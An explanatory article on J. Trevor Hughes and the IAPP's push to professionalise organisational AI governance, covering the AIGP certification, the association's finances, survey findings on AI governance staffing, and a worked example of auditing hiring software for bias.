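# J. Trevor Hughes on AI governance as a profession and the regulation of AI

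## From privacy law to AI governance: Hughes and the IAPP

J. Trevor Hughes is the president and chief executive of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a non-profit membership body in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Its members are privacy lawyers, data protection officers and engineers who look after personal data in companies, public bodies and charities. The IAPP has also trained people to govern AI since 2023 and certified them since 2024. Hughes argues that AI rules achieve nothing without trained people in organisations to carry them out, and that the training has to start before the laws are in place.

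AI governance here means the policies, roles, assessments and checks by which an organisation controls how it builds, buys and uses AI. Other writers also use the phrase for treaties and national legislation, but Hughes's subject is the work inside organisations. A bank buying a credit-scoring model, for instance, might have someone write down what the model is for, test it for bias, check it against lending and privacy law, settle who may switch it off, and review it again once it is running. Anyone who does this work is an AI governance professional, whatever field they came from.

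### Hughes's career

Hughes comes from Canada. He studied political science at the University of Massachusetts and law at the University of Maine, where he still teaches as an adjunct professor. According to *Trevor Hughes*, a biography for a 2019 privacy event, he was first corporate counsel at the insurer UnumProvident, where he worked on advertising and online insurance sales, and then director of privacy and corporate counsel at Engage, an online media and software company. Business NH Magazine counts him among the earliest privacy leaders in the United States.

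He also ran two trade associations. The Network Advertising Initiative dealt with privacy in online advertising, and the Email Sender and Provider Coalition worked on email policy and practices. He therefore came to privacy as a lawyer and representative for industries that used personal data for marketing, not as a regulator or campaigner.

The association's own histories show that Hughes joined the IAPP after it was founded, though some descriptions call him its founder. It had about 100 members in 2000, when Agnes Bundy Scanlan, the privacy officer of Fleet Bank, volunteered as the first chair of its board, according to McGrail's *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*. Hughes arrived in December 2002. Bryant's *Celebrating 20 years* reports that the association's newsletter announced his appointment as executive director that month, when it had 300 members and was called the International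 Association of Privacy Officers. Bundy Scanlan hired him, and a fellow member, Harriet Pearson, recalled that his work at the Network Advertising Initiative had caught the board's attention. Hughes also gave the figure of 300 members to Business NH Magazine, which reported that the association had a volunteer board and no headquarters at the time. His official IAPP biography, *J. Trevor Hughes, CIPP*, does not call him the founder. Nearly all of the association's growth happened under him, which may be why some people think he founded it.

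### The association and its income

The work that IAPP members do was barely a job at first. IBM made Pearson its chief privacy officer in 1999, and Hughes remembers a field made up largely of people posting privacy statements on websites. Bundy Scanlan asked "What's that?" when Fleet Bank's head of human resources suggested she apply to be privacy officer. She left a department of 200 people for an office of three, including her.

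New laws then created the demand. The United States passed a financial privacy statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, in 1999, and California's data breach notification law followed in 2003. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, had the largest effect. It obliges some organisations to appoint a data protection officer. IAPP membership was 10,000 in 2012 and about 25,000 in January 2017, according to Hughes in Computerworld. By 2018 it had passed 45,000, after two years of 45% growth, which the association attributed to the GDPR and the political attention around it. It reached 78,000 in January 2023, according to the HR Policy Association's *J. Trevor Hughes*. IAPP's *About* gives the latest figure, more than 90,000 members in 155 countries. A second version of the page instead lists "100,000+ professionals", a looser category that may include people who aren't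 dues-paying members.

The association's finances follow the same pattern. ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, a collection of its tax filings, shows that income from programme services (the courses, exams, events and memberships it sells) rose from $14.5 million in 2016 to $41.3 million in 2018. It fell to $29.2 million in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, then rose to $63.7 million by 2024. Between 2013 and 2024, total revenue grew from $12.0 million to $71.3 million, and Hughes's reported pay, excluding other benefits, rose from $319,380 to $1,174,232. The association ended 2024 with a surplus of $11.2 million.

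The IAPP's 2022 filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, gives the most useful breakdown of what it sells. Training and certification brought in $18.9 million, events $18.7 million, membership dues $12.9 million, and advertising and publications $3.1 million. American tax law classes the IAPP as a business league, the category for chambers of commerce and similar bodies, so it has no shareholders but is not a charity, and donors cannot deduct gifts to it.

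The IAPP calls itself "policy neutral". Grant Thornton's *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, a background sheet from about 2018 that the accounting firm hosts, has the fullest explanation. According to the sheet, the association does not lobby or argue for any position on privacy issues, and it offers a "big tent" in which its members, including regulators, campaign groups and advertising technology companies, can disagree. The 2022 tax return is consistent with this. Its line for lobbying fees is empty, though that line covers only payments to outside lobbyists. Opinion articles on the IAPP's website can take sides. In an editor's note on one column, the IAPP (2025) explains that it publishes them so that members hear a broad range of views.

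The neutrality has one stated exception. The background sheet says that the IAPP takes no policy position "beyond its mission to define, support and improve the privacy profession". Hughes can call for organisations to employ more trained people without breaking the rule, because that falls within the mission. The association can also gain from laws it does not lobby for. Hughes told Business NH Magazine that a national American privacy law would be "a massive catalyst for growth and change", and that the IAPP would train the people companies then needed.

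### The AI Governance Center

The IAPP opened its AI Governance Center on 10 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. The unit's first offerings were a weekly newsletter, an annual conference, a training course and a certification. In a letter to members that day, the IAPP said its board had approved the unit unanimously and told privacy staff that many of them were "already doing the work".

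The evidence for that was a survey, the 2023 Privacy and AI Governance Report, which the IAPP produced with FTI Consulting. The IAPP (2023) reported in its press release that, among respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance, over 50% were building it on top of a privacy programme and over 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. A privacy assessment is a structured review, done before a project starts, of what personal data the project will use, whom it could harm and how to reduce the harm. Much of such a review can be applied to an AI system with little change.

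The first figure covers only respondents who were already designing something, a condition that CPO Magazine's *IAPP Report* dropped when it gave the figure as "over half of organizations". Both figures describe where organisations started and don't show whether privacy tools are good at catching what goes wrong with AI. According to CPO Magazine, the top risk in the same report was harmful bias, and a company can handle all personal data lawfully and still end up with a biased model. The report also found that tools and skills were lagging.

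Omer Tene, a former chief knowledge officer of the IAPP and a friend of Hughes, suggested on LinkedIn that privacy and AI should perhaps mix less than Hughes wanted. A 2025 IAPP column treats the suggestion as partly mischief and describes the two fields as by then clearly intertwined.

At the launch, Hughes said in the press release that privacy professionals had experience they could transfer to AI, and that the skills were needed "at scale, and quickly". He also told Tech Brew (2023) that an AI bill of rights, risk frameworks and research centres were all essential, but that "none of it means anything if there aren't people inside organizations" to do the work. This claim recurs in his later statements.

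The Center's first advisory board had 17 members, five of whom were also directors of the IAPP that year. It included the chief privacy officers of Microsoft, Google and IBM, as well as academics, law firm partners, an adviser from the American standards agency NIST and a Singaporean regulator. Late in 2023 the association appointed Ashley Casovan as the Center's first managing director. Casovan had earlier led the development of Canada's government policy on responsible AI. *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance* (Swift, 2024) calls it the first such national policy in the world. At the first conference, in Boston in November 2023, the compliance software company OneTrust announced that it had become a "foundational supporter" (*Preparing organizations for the next trust frontier*, OneTrust, 2023). The current advisory board, listed on IAPP's *AI governance*,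 includes in-house lawyers from the AI developers OpenAI and Cohere.

### The AIGP certification

The Center's main product is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. Work on it began with a syllabus, which the IAPP calls a body of knowledge. eDiscovery Today's *AI Governance Professional Body of Knowledge Released by IAPP* (2023) dates the first version, which had six parts, to June 2023. The IAPP (2024) announced the exam on 5 March 2024 and put it on sale on 2 April. Two days later, about 200 people took it at the association's Global Privacy Summit in Washington.

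The syllabus now has four parts, set out in the IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026):

1. Foundations: what AI is, why it needs governance, and how to set expectations and policies for it within an organisation.
2. Laws, standards and frameworks: how privacy law and other existing law apply to AI, what AI-specific laws contain, and which industry standards and tools exist.
3. Development: governing the design and building of a system, the data that trains and tests it, and its release and maintenance.
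4. Deployment and use: deciding whether to deploy a system, assessing it, and controlling it once people are using it.

The IAPP revises its exam content as the law changes. The part on AI-specific laws had centred on the EU AI Act, but for exams from 2 February 2026 the IAPP widened it to cover other AI legislation that has since passed, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*.

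Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions in two and three-quarter hours, with a 15-minute break, at a test centre or at home under remote supervision. Only 85 are scored. Some questions are tied to case studies, and some require several correct options and give no credit for a partly right answer. One sample question asks for the main purpose of an AI impact assessment, and the choices include the return on investment and the system's potential benefits and harms.

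A board of experts uses statistical analysis of the questions to help decide how many correct answers are needed to pass. The IAPP converts that number to 300 on a scale from 100 to 500, so a score of 300 does not mean 60% correct. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* explains that candidates get a percentage for each part of the syllabus but never learn how many questions they got right.

The IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2023), in the version effective from April 2024, sets no prerequisites for the exam, so a candidate needs no degree, job or course. The study guide recommends at least 30 hours of preparation. The IAPP's store page, *AIGP Exam*, lists the price as $649 for members and $799 for others, the same as at the launch. Membership costs $295 a year, so someone who wants only the certificate pays less without joining.

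The IAPP's certification page says that the AIGP demonstrates that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI, while its study guide claims only "a fundamental understanding of AI governance" and comprehension of best practices. The exam supports the second description. A pass is reasonable evidence that on the day of the exam the holder knew the vocabulary, the main laws and the usual order of the work, and could apply them to a short written case. It cannot show that the holder has ever carried out an impact assessment, or could get an engineering team to delay a launch because of one. The handbook says that the exam determines "professional competence and experience", but a test with no entry requirements cannot check experience. The IAPP does require experience for its Privacy Law Specialist designation for American lawyers, according to IAPP's *Certification*.

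The certificate lasts two years, and to renew it a holder must earn 20 credits of continuing education and either remain a member or pay $250. (The study guide lists the 20 credits as annual, but the store page and the handbook both give them per two-year term.) An hour at a conference usually earns one credit, up to 12 per event, so two conferences can cover the requirement. Practical work such as drafting AI policies, auditing systems or attacking them to find weaknesses counts for at most seven credits. Holders must report any activities outside the IAPP's own, subject to random audits. Those who fall short face suspension, and must eventually retake the exam if they do not make up the credits.

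The AIGP also lacks the outside accreditation that the IAPP's main privacy certificates have. The ANSI National Accreditation Board checks certification schemes against ISO 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four accredited credentials, all in privacy. The FAQ page makes this less clear by saying that "IAPP's certifications" have the board's recognition. The lack of accreditation does not mean the exam is poor, and the IAPP says that separate groups of experts wrote the AIGP course and exam, which is the kind of separation that accreditation requires. But employers have to rely on the IAPP's word for the quality of the AIGP more than they do for the older certificates.

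The number of people who hold the AIGP is unclear. The IAPP says on its certification pages that more than 41,000 people hold at least one of its certificates, but it gives no separate number for the AIGP. When Hughes gave a figure of "over 4,000" in March 2024, he was counting people who had signed up for the training course, and no one had yet sat the exam.

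## The case for an AI governance profession, from 2023

Hughes makes his case for training these people most fully in *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, an essay he contributed to. The IAPP published it in 2023, while the EU AI Act was still in draft.

### The argument of the essay

The IAPP's essay starts by arguing that rules are "reduced to just words" unless people put them into practice. Suppose a law requires employers to check their hiring software for bias. Someone in each company has to find out which systems the law covers, arrange the tests, and decide what to do if a system fails. A regulator can't do this for thousands of companies. The essay also argues that an established profession can respond to new risks more nimbly than regulation and enforcement alone. Casovan made the same basic point about people in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* on 2 December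 2026, writing that they remain central whichever approach to AI risk one takes.

The IAPP based its argument about timing on the history of the GDPR. Privacy was already a growing field when regulators began to require organisations to name a qualified person responsible for compliance. Demand then rose much faster than the IAPP had expected, and organisations were still catching up long after the law took effect. The IAPP estimated that the world was still short of tens of thousands of privacy staff, and thought that earlier investment in the profession would have reduced the shortage.

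The IAPP expected AI to need more people, and sooner, with "hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals required "in short order". Training has to start before a law passes. Otherwise companies will apply the law late or badly, and meanwhile keep releasing systems that nobody has checked. The IAPP expected that fixing this later would cost far more.

The claim that rules need people to implement them is hard to dispute, but the GDPR comparison is weaker. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016 and applied it from 2018, so organisations had two years to prepare. Some probably fell behind because they delayed spending until the deadline, and a larger supply of trained people would not have changed that. The surge in demand also followed a legal duty to appoint someone. This is good evidence that such a duty creates jobs, but it doesn't show that employers will hire people who trained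 before the duty existed. The essay also gives no calculation for its estimate of hundreds of thousands.

### Four conditions for a profession

According to the essay, a profession needs specialist knowledge, credentials, recognition in regulation, and norms and ethics. In late 2026, AI governance has plenty of written knowledge and several credentials, but regulators give it little recognition and it has no code of ethics that people must follow to practise.

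The IAPP uses "specialist knowledge" to mean shared methods that professional associations, governments and international bodies keep up to date. These include the AIGP's syllabus and textbook, and the standards and frameworks that the exam covers. The content is still changing, but newcomers now have material to study.

The essay points out that international accreditation bodies often recognise the certificates of modern professions. The AIGP doesn't have that recognition yet, and it has competition. Maundrill (2026), in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, reported in October that ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, was adding an AI credential focused on governance. This gives employers a choice, but it also means that no single certificate yet marks someone as qualified the way a bar exam does for lawyers.

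The GDPR comparison depends on regulators recognizing the profession, and the essay's examples of this are weak. US Executive Order 13960 requires federal agencies to name responsible officials and train them, but it doesn't apply to companies. Under a proposed Canadian code for generative AI, companies would designate responsible staff. Drafts of the EU AI Act required human oversight of high-risk systems by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The final Act kept that requirement but created no equivalent of the GDPR's data protection officer, so a company can comply by training a manager it already employs.

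Hughes could answer that laws create work even when they don't create a post. He told British parliamentarians in March 2025 that the share of the world's population living under a comprehensive privacy law had risen from 10% in 2020 to 82%, and that the profession had grown to match. His wording may not be exact, because the record of the meeting by the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025), is what its publisher calls a "creative transcript". But the 10% was an estimate by the research firm Gartner, while the 82% was the IAPP's own. IAPP membership also only about doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 88,000. New laws do seem to bring in members, but not nearly in proportion to the number of people they cover.

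Norms and ethics are furthest from being in place. The essay's models are law and medicine, where a professional who breaks the code of conduct can lose the right to practise. Nobody needs a licence to do AI governance, so someone who lost the AIGP could keep working. Many principles for ethical AI have been published, but most concern how a company should behave and give little help to an employee whose manager wants a risk assessment to show no problems.

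### The "unicorn" and the division of the work

In the same 2025 speech, Hughes was more precise about where the people would come from. AI governance professionals "actually don't exist", he said, because the work combines cybersecurity, data protection, algorithmic discrimination, consumer protection, and risk and safety. Someone expert in all of them would be "a unicorn". Employers therefore have to move people from related fields and teach them what they lack. The 2023 essay had also argued for easy routes into the work for existing professionals, but it called them "only a partial solution", whereas the speech presented retraining as the main answer.

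Hughes told Tech Brew in 2023 that privacy staff had "massively transferable skills" but were new to algorithmic bias, fairness and tests for discrimination, and that content moderation and intellectual property raised further issues for them. A privacy lawyer can soon learn to ask for a bias test, but judging whether the test was any good requires some knowledge of statistics, which 30 hours of exam preparation won't provide.

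If no one person can do all the work, an organisation has to divide it up. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* set out the IAPP's way of doing so on 30 September 2026. The IAPP drew on its surveys from 2023 to 2026 and on outside research, much of it about AI assurance, the checking of AI systems against set criteria. From January to July 2026 it also collected public job descriptions that explicitly called for AI governance work, from several regions and industries. It sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It then described the jobs using a template that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had used for security roles. The framework has two parts, one for the executives accountable for AI governance and one for the professionals who carry it out.

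Casovan's practical reason for the exercise is that many of these jobs overlap. Product, legal, engineering and policy teams all work on AI governance, and without a clear division of responsibilities they duplicate work or pursue conflicting goals. The IAPP hopes to link the roles to courses or to a standard such as the EU's e-Competence Framework, but Casovan thinks the job market has to mature first.

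The framework fits Hughes's point about the unicorn well, but it fits the AIGP less well because the AIGP is a single exam for everyone. Certificate holders in technical and legal roles would share a vocabulary, which would help them work together, but each would need a good deal of further training in their own part of the job. The framework also affects how to read Hughes's forecasts, because hundreds of thousands of people is a very large workforce if only full-time specialists count, but not if it includes product managers who fill in an AI risk assessment twice a year.

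### What the IAPP's survey found

The most detailed figures on this workforce are in the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which the association published in April 2025 with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered the survey behind it in spring 2024, and seven companies supplied case studies. The survey's percentages are a poor guide to organisations in general. The respondents' employers have 24,565 employees on average, and 65% have their headquarters in North America. These employers also probably take governance more seriously than most, since their staff chose to answer a privacy association's survey.

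Among these respondents, 77% said that their organisation was working on AI governance. The figure for organisations already using AI was nearly 90% in the report and "over 85%" in an accompanying IAPP infographic. Even among those not yet using AI, 30% said they were working on it. But an organisation can be "working on" governance without having done much, and only 39% of respondents' organisations had an AI governance committee.

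Few organisations had a separate department for AI governance. Privacy teams led the work in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, IT in 17% and data governance in 10%. The most senior person responsible for it ultimately reported to the general counsel in 23%, to the chief executive in 17% and to the chief information officer in 14%.

Hughes told the parliamentarians that in over 50% of organisations "the file labeled 'AI risk'" was going to the privacy or data protection leader, much as he had told Tech Brew two years earlier. The survey supports a weaker claim. Privacy teams often share the work, and 57% of respondents expected theirs to become more involved, but they lead it in fewer than a quarter of organisations. The IAPP (2024) reported the same difference in its 2023 survey, sponsored by the accounting firm EY, in which 63% of organisations had given privacy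 teams some AI governance duties and 16% had made them the lead.

The IAPP also suggested that privacy and ethics teams were the better choice to lead AI governance, based on how confident respondents were that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The figure was 67% where privacy led AI governance, 74% where ethics and compliance did, and 36% where IT did. This evidence is weak, because respondents' confidence doesn't show that their organisation can comply, and the organisations differ in other ways. Those that put ethics and compliance in charge had 43,460 employees on average, far more than the rest, and those that put IT in charge were less likely to use AI at all.

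### Demand and hiring

Only 10 of 671 respondents said their organisation would need no additional AI governance staff in the following year. Most (78%) expected to need between one and ten more, and the average was 9.8. But only 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional at the time, and the IAPP saw no sign that teams would grow significantly in 2025.

Retraining explains part of this gap, since a company that gives the work to its existing staff doesn't advertise a job. Limited money explains some of the rest, and 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient. Among organisations with budgets under $100,000, which might not pay for one senior specialist, 6% were recruiting, compared with 38% of those with more than $5 million.

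Respondents also reported what made AI governance difficult to deliver. Some cited a shortage of qualified AI professionals (31% in the detailed results but 23.5% in the report's summary, which doesn't explain the difference), and 32% cited their budget. Larger shares, 49% each, cited a poor understanding of AI and a poor understanding of the organisation's compliance duties. These two results support Hughes's case because training is the obvious remedy, but engineers and managers would need it as well as governance specialists.

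Only 13% named a lack of professional training or certification. In the 2023 survey, 33% did, according to the IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, and 31% reported a lack of qualified people, according to the IAPP's press release. If the questions were comparable, training had become much easier to find within about a year, but the shortage of qualified people had not eased.

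In March 2025 Hughes put the number of professionals needed at "tens of thousands, if not hundreds of thousands", a little lower than in the essay. At the survey's figure of 9.8 people per organisation, about 10,000 similar organisations would need 100,000 people. There are probably that many large organisations in the world, so the forecast is plausible as a count of people who will have some AI governance duties. It is much less plausible as a forecast of vacancies, because if 8% of those 10,000 organisations were recruiting, only 800 would have a job to offer.

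The survey is now more than two years old, and the IAPP's later reports, such as its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* and the *Digital Risk Report 2026* by LaLonde and Jones, cover digital governance and risk as a whole. Other organisations' figures from 2026 are mixed. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) counts one governance job for every seven jobs building AI. That could mean companies are neglecting governance, but nobody has established the right ratio. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 90% of respondents believed that employees in their organisation were using AI, and governance was lagging behind.

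Hughes wants to retrain privacy professionals for AI governance, but ISACA (2026), which surveyed more than 1,800 of them, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight members to five in a year. Hughes said in 2025 that over 80% of the IAPP members who answered its survey had taken on issues outside privacy in the previous two years. If both figures are roughly right, smaller teams are doing more kinds of work. Training can teach these people what they need to know for AI governance, but they would still need time to do the work.

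### Objections and conflicts of interest

In a 2025 IAPP column answering Omer Tene, Kris Klein, who leads the IAPP in Canada, added that cybersecurity belonged in the mix with privacy and AI, because both depend on secure systems. His answer describes what happened, but Tene had asked whether the fields should mix so much. A privacy team may be very good at reviewing a chatbot that handles customer records but have little to offer on a model that controls factory machinery and uses no personal data. Hughes's list of what privacy staff don't know gives Tene some support. The better reply to Tene is that companies need someone to start now, and privacy teams already know how to run an impact assessment.

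The IAPP's income is a more serious problem. The association tells governments and employers that a profession needs credentials, and it sells those credentials, along with a printed AIGP textbook for $95. This is a reason to be careful with the numbers, especially as ISACA and Vanta also sell certificates or software to the same market. It doesn't make the argument wrong, since an organisation could accept all of it and send its staff to ISACA or a university.

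Credo AI's part in the Profession Report raises a similar worry. Its policy director, Evi Fuelle, co-wrote the foreword, which predicted that AI governance would become "a strategic differentiator" for companies in 2025, and the report also quotes the company's chief executive. Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck (2023), in *Credo AI’s Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference*, describe Credo AI as a foundational supporter of the AI Governance Center. OneTrust is another. The report's figures are still more useful than its commentary, because it explains where the data came from and includes results that suit neither publisher, such as the 8% recruiting and the 13% who lacked training or certification.

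The AI companies' influence is harder to assess. Casovan credits the Center's advisory board, whose members include lawyers from OpenAI and Cohere, with valuable input on the Skills Framework. ENISA and the World Anti-Doping Agency, which has its own standards for professionals, also gave advice. Cohere and IBM are among the Profession Report's case studies. People who do this work inside AI companies know what it involves, and a framework written without them would probably be worse. The risk is that companies help to define a job whose holders will sometimes have to tell them to stop. In medicine and law, the profession's rules give people some protection when they refuse an employer, but AI governance professionals don't yet have that.

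## What organisations should do, from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, in an interview for InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?*, Hughes said that before AI laws arrived, companies should adopt ethical principles aimed at reducing harm, check whether their systems produce discriminatory outcomes, and make sure the training data comes from a broad and appropriate pool. He also said they should share information about risks and compare practices. Hughes worried about training data because many systems learn from public data sets, which carry the prejudices of the societies that produced them.

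Some of this advice suits a company that builds its own AI better than one that buys it. A buyer can check outcomes, but the vendor probably won't let it inspect the training data. Sharing information about risks may also mean admitting problems to competitors. Hughes thought privacy professionals, with some training, could help catch problems such as biased results. Two years later he described how hard it was for them and other departments to work together.

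### Digital entropy

On 13 March 2025 Hughes spoke in the House of Lords to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, which brings together members of both houses of the British parliament. The other speakers were two IAPP colleagues and executives from BT, GE HealthCare and the data broker ZoomInfo. According to the group's record, Hughes said that AI raises issues of privacy, competition, intellectual property, consumer safety and discrimination all at once. Most organisations handle these issues in separate departments, with no common structure.

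A privacy and AI leader in London told Hughes this was like an operation in which the anaesthetist, nurse and surgeon all want the best outcome for the patient but speak different languages and may not talk to each other.

Hughes and the IAPP call this disorder "digital entropy", after the second law of thermodynamics, which Hughes summarised as all systems heading towards disorder. His remedy was to add energy to the system through new policy and large numbers of newly trained people. He also said the second law is "not an immutable law", which is wrong as physics. The comparison still works, because the law applies to isolated systems, and a refrigerator stays cold as long as it has power.

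New policy is the weaker half of the remedy, because more laws would add to the disorder in regulation unless they shared principles with the existing ones. Joe Jones, the IAPP's research director, had just told the same meeting that people often call British digital regulation an "alphabet soup". Janine McKelvey of BT said her company faced laws in 180 countries and couldn't build something that complied exactly with all of them, so she looked for principles the laws shared and tried to cover at least 80% of those.

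### The IAPP's three stages

Hughes's evidence came from the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2024* (2024). For the report, IAPP researchers interviewed more than 20 senior decision-makers and used the spring 2024 survey behind the Profession Report. The IAPP (2024) announced that 69% of the chief privacy officers surveyed had gained responsibility for AI governance. In the announcement, Hughes spoke of "massive disorder" and urged organisations to appoint leaders to deal with it.

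The report sorts organisations into three stages, which Kanthasamy, in *The increasing need to address digital governance*, defines roughly as follows:

- Analog: each department governs its own area, and the organisation has no common approach.
- Augmented: departments work together through defined processes and structures.
- Aligned: the organisation has streamlined those processes and structures into a single approach.

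Hughes told the parliamentarians that very few organisations would put themselves at the top stage. The following year, the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025) reported that 35% of organisations were analog, 48% augmented and 17% aligned. The figures come from a survey of IAPP members by Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025), which drew more than 600 responses between April and June. In 2026 the IAPP wrote that the silos between privacy, cybersecurity, AI and other fields had "effectively collapsed", which is hard to reconcile with a third of respondents describing a siloed approach a year earlier.

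Kanthasamy doesn't think every organisation should rush to the top stage, and that seems right. A small firm with two AI tools may need little more than a monthly meeting. The model also measures how closely an organisation coordinates its work, not how often its systems hurt someone.

### Reasons to act without a law

On a panel in February 2026, Hughes argued that businesses have to respond to risk because it exists whether or not there is a law, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026). He then told a story about the White House first getting electricity in 1891. President Benjamin Harrison and his wife Caroline were too frightened to touch the light switches, so they hired Ike Hoover, an electrician from the Edison Company, to do it for them. Hughes concluded that "we won't use it if we don't trust it".

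The Harrisons did use the lights, but they paid someone else to take the risk, so the story doesn't quite have that moral. Companies can do the same with AI if the people who decide to use it are not the ones who bear the risk.

At the London meeting, Simon McDougall of ZoomInfo had given a better example of why trust matters. He described his company's interest in AI governance as partly "cold, hard capitalism". Corporate customers wanted to know whether ZoomInfo would train its models on their data or mix it with other people's. The company obtained third-party certifications that helped answer these questions.

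### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer that hires in New York City wants to buy software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants.

In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, a November 2026 column for the IAPP's website, Ivan Houlihan of Ireland's investment agency recommends that every use of AI have a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support its approval. The human resources department will use the tool, so its head becomes the owner. Several other departments then have decisions to make.

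| Department | What it has to settle |
|---|---|
| Human resources | Which jobs the tool covers, and when recruiters should overrule it |
| Privacy | What data the tool uses, how long the vendor keeps it, and whether the vendor trains on it |
| Legal | Which discrimination and hiring laws apply, and what applicants must be told |
| Data science | Whether the tool favours some groups, and whether its ranking predicts who does the job well |
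| Security | Who can see the applications, and which other systems the tool can reach |
| Procurement | Whether the contract allows testing and requires notice of changes |

The retailer could get the decision wrong even if each department did its own part well. The privacy team might tell the vendor not to collect applicants' sex or ethnicity, because the tool doesn't need that information to rank them. The data scientists would then have no way to test the tool for bias. This is the operating-theatre problem. The two teams can solve it in one conversation, perhaps by agreeing to keep the sensitive data separate and use it only for tests.

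The retailer has to extend its usual privacy impact assessment beyond personal data. It should check whether the tool selects some groups less often, whether the qualities it scores matter for the job, whether a rejected applicant can get a person to review the application, and whether recruiters will in practice read beyond the top of the list.

If 400 men and 300 women apply during a trial and the tool shortlists 100 of the men and 45 of the women, it has selected 25% of the men and 15% of the women. The impact ratio is 15 divided by 25, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that New York's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit no more than a year before the tool is used, a public summary that includes the impact ratios, and notice to candidates. Fines start at $500. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the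 retailer has to decide what to do about the 0.6.

Older laws also apply to AI. According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI systems, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against the company iTutorGroup showed that existing discrimination statutes cover AI hiring tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court allowed applicants to pursue the software vendor as an agent of the employers. A company with no AI-specific laws to follow in 2023 therefore still had to follow existing ones. Hughes told the London meeting that many AI issues fall under laws people already know how to apply.

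Because the tool affects people's livelihoods, a committee of senior managers, not human resources alone, should decide whether to approve it. The committee might refuse, or allow a longer trial in which recruiters read every application while the vendor investigates the gap. After approval, human resources recalculates the selection rates every month, an independent auditor repeats the test every year, and the owner has the power to switch the tool off.

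### BT, Mastercard, TELUS and Boston Consulting Group

BT would give much of this work to one department. McKelvey is its general counsel for data, AI and security, a combination she called quite new in the UK. Her team has more compliance and assurance staff than lawyers. BT has added questions about human rights and ethics to the impact assessments it built for the GDPR. It is also building on its GDPR records to make an inventory of the AI it develops and uses. McKelvey used the EU AI Act's risk categories as a "scarecrow", a frame for the details of other laws and standards.

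The other three companies supplied case studies for the IAPP's Profession Report. At Mastercard, a central team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens the company's AI projects. The team would send the applicant-ranking tool, as potentially high-risk, to an AI and Data Council co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. The council reviews these cases and advises on how to reduce the risks, but may or may not have the power to veto a project.

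TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, spreads the work more widely. Trained "data stewards" in each part of the business help colleagues with AI impact assessments. The retailer's equivalent would work in human resources. Any employee can also join a "Purple Team" that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses and then looks for fixes, so a recruiter might notice a problem that a lawyer would miss.

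Boston Consulting Group uses software it built after finding that no commercial product met its needs. Its consultants get a first estimate of the risks before a project starts and a full impact assessment once it goes ahead. Specialists record new risks and safeguards as they work, and the project's executive sponsors can follow the changes. A council of senior executives reviews every high-risk use.

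All four companies bring several departments together, as Hughes recommends, and BT, Mastercard and TELUS built on earlier privacy work, as he expected. But the companies' own accounts are mostly about what happens before launch. Lara Liss of GE HealthCare emphasised what happens afterwards more, telling the London meeting that AI needs change control and monitoring throughout its life. None of the four accounts describes a system the company rejected or withdrew, or gives figures on harm.

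### Evidence on harm

Most organisations would struggle to produce such figures. In the Profession Report survey, 61% of respondents named a lack of tangible metrics as a difficulty in reporting on AI governance. Respondents whose organisations had an AI governance committee were less likely to complain of an unclear mandate or a board that didn't understand AI, but they were no less likely to cite a lack of metrics.

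One study shows that a well-organised responsible AI (RAI) programme can produce little besides documents. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings at a technology organisation that was trying to spread RAI practices. The governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation, and another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. In project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing.

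The researchers studied only one organisation and mostly saw meetings, not daily work. Still, although it already had the kind of people Hughes wants to train, those building the systems lacked interest. Nahar and colleagues then tried a different approach with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Those who read surprising, specific stories about how their own kind of system could hurt someone spent ten times longer looking for harms than those who read ordinary stories, and found more kinds of harm. The experiment measured attention and didn't track whether any product became safer.

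The wider research has the same gap. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found that specialist jobs had become more common and fairness tests more routine, which supports Hughes's view that a profession is forming. But some studies of finance, human resources and healthcare found that companies required fairness tests without giving anyone the expertise to run them. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the research shows much more about what people do than about whether it helps.

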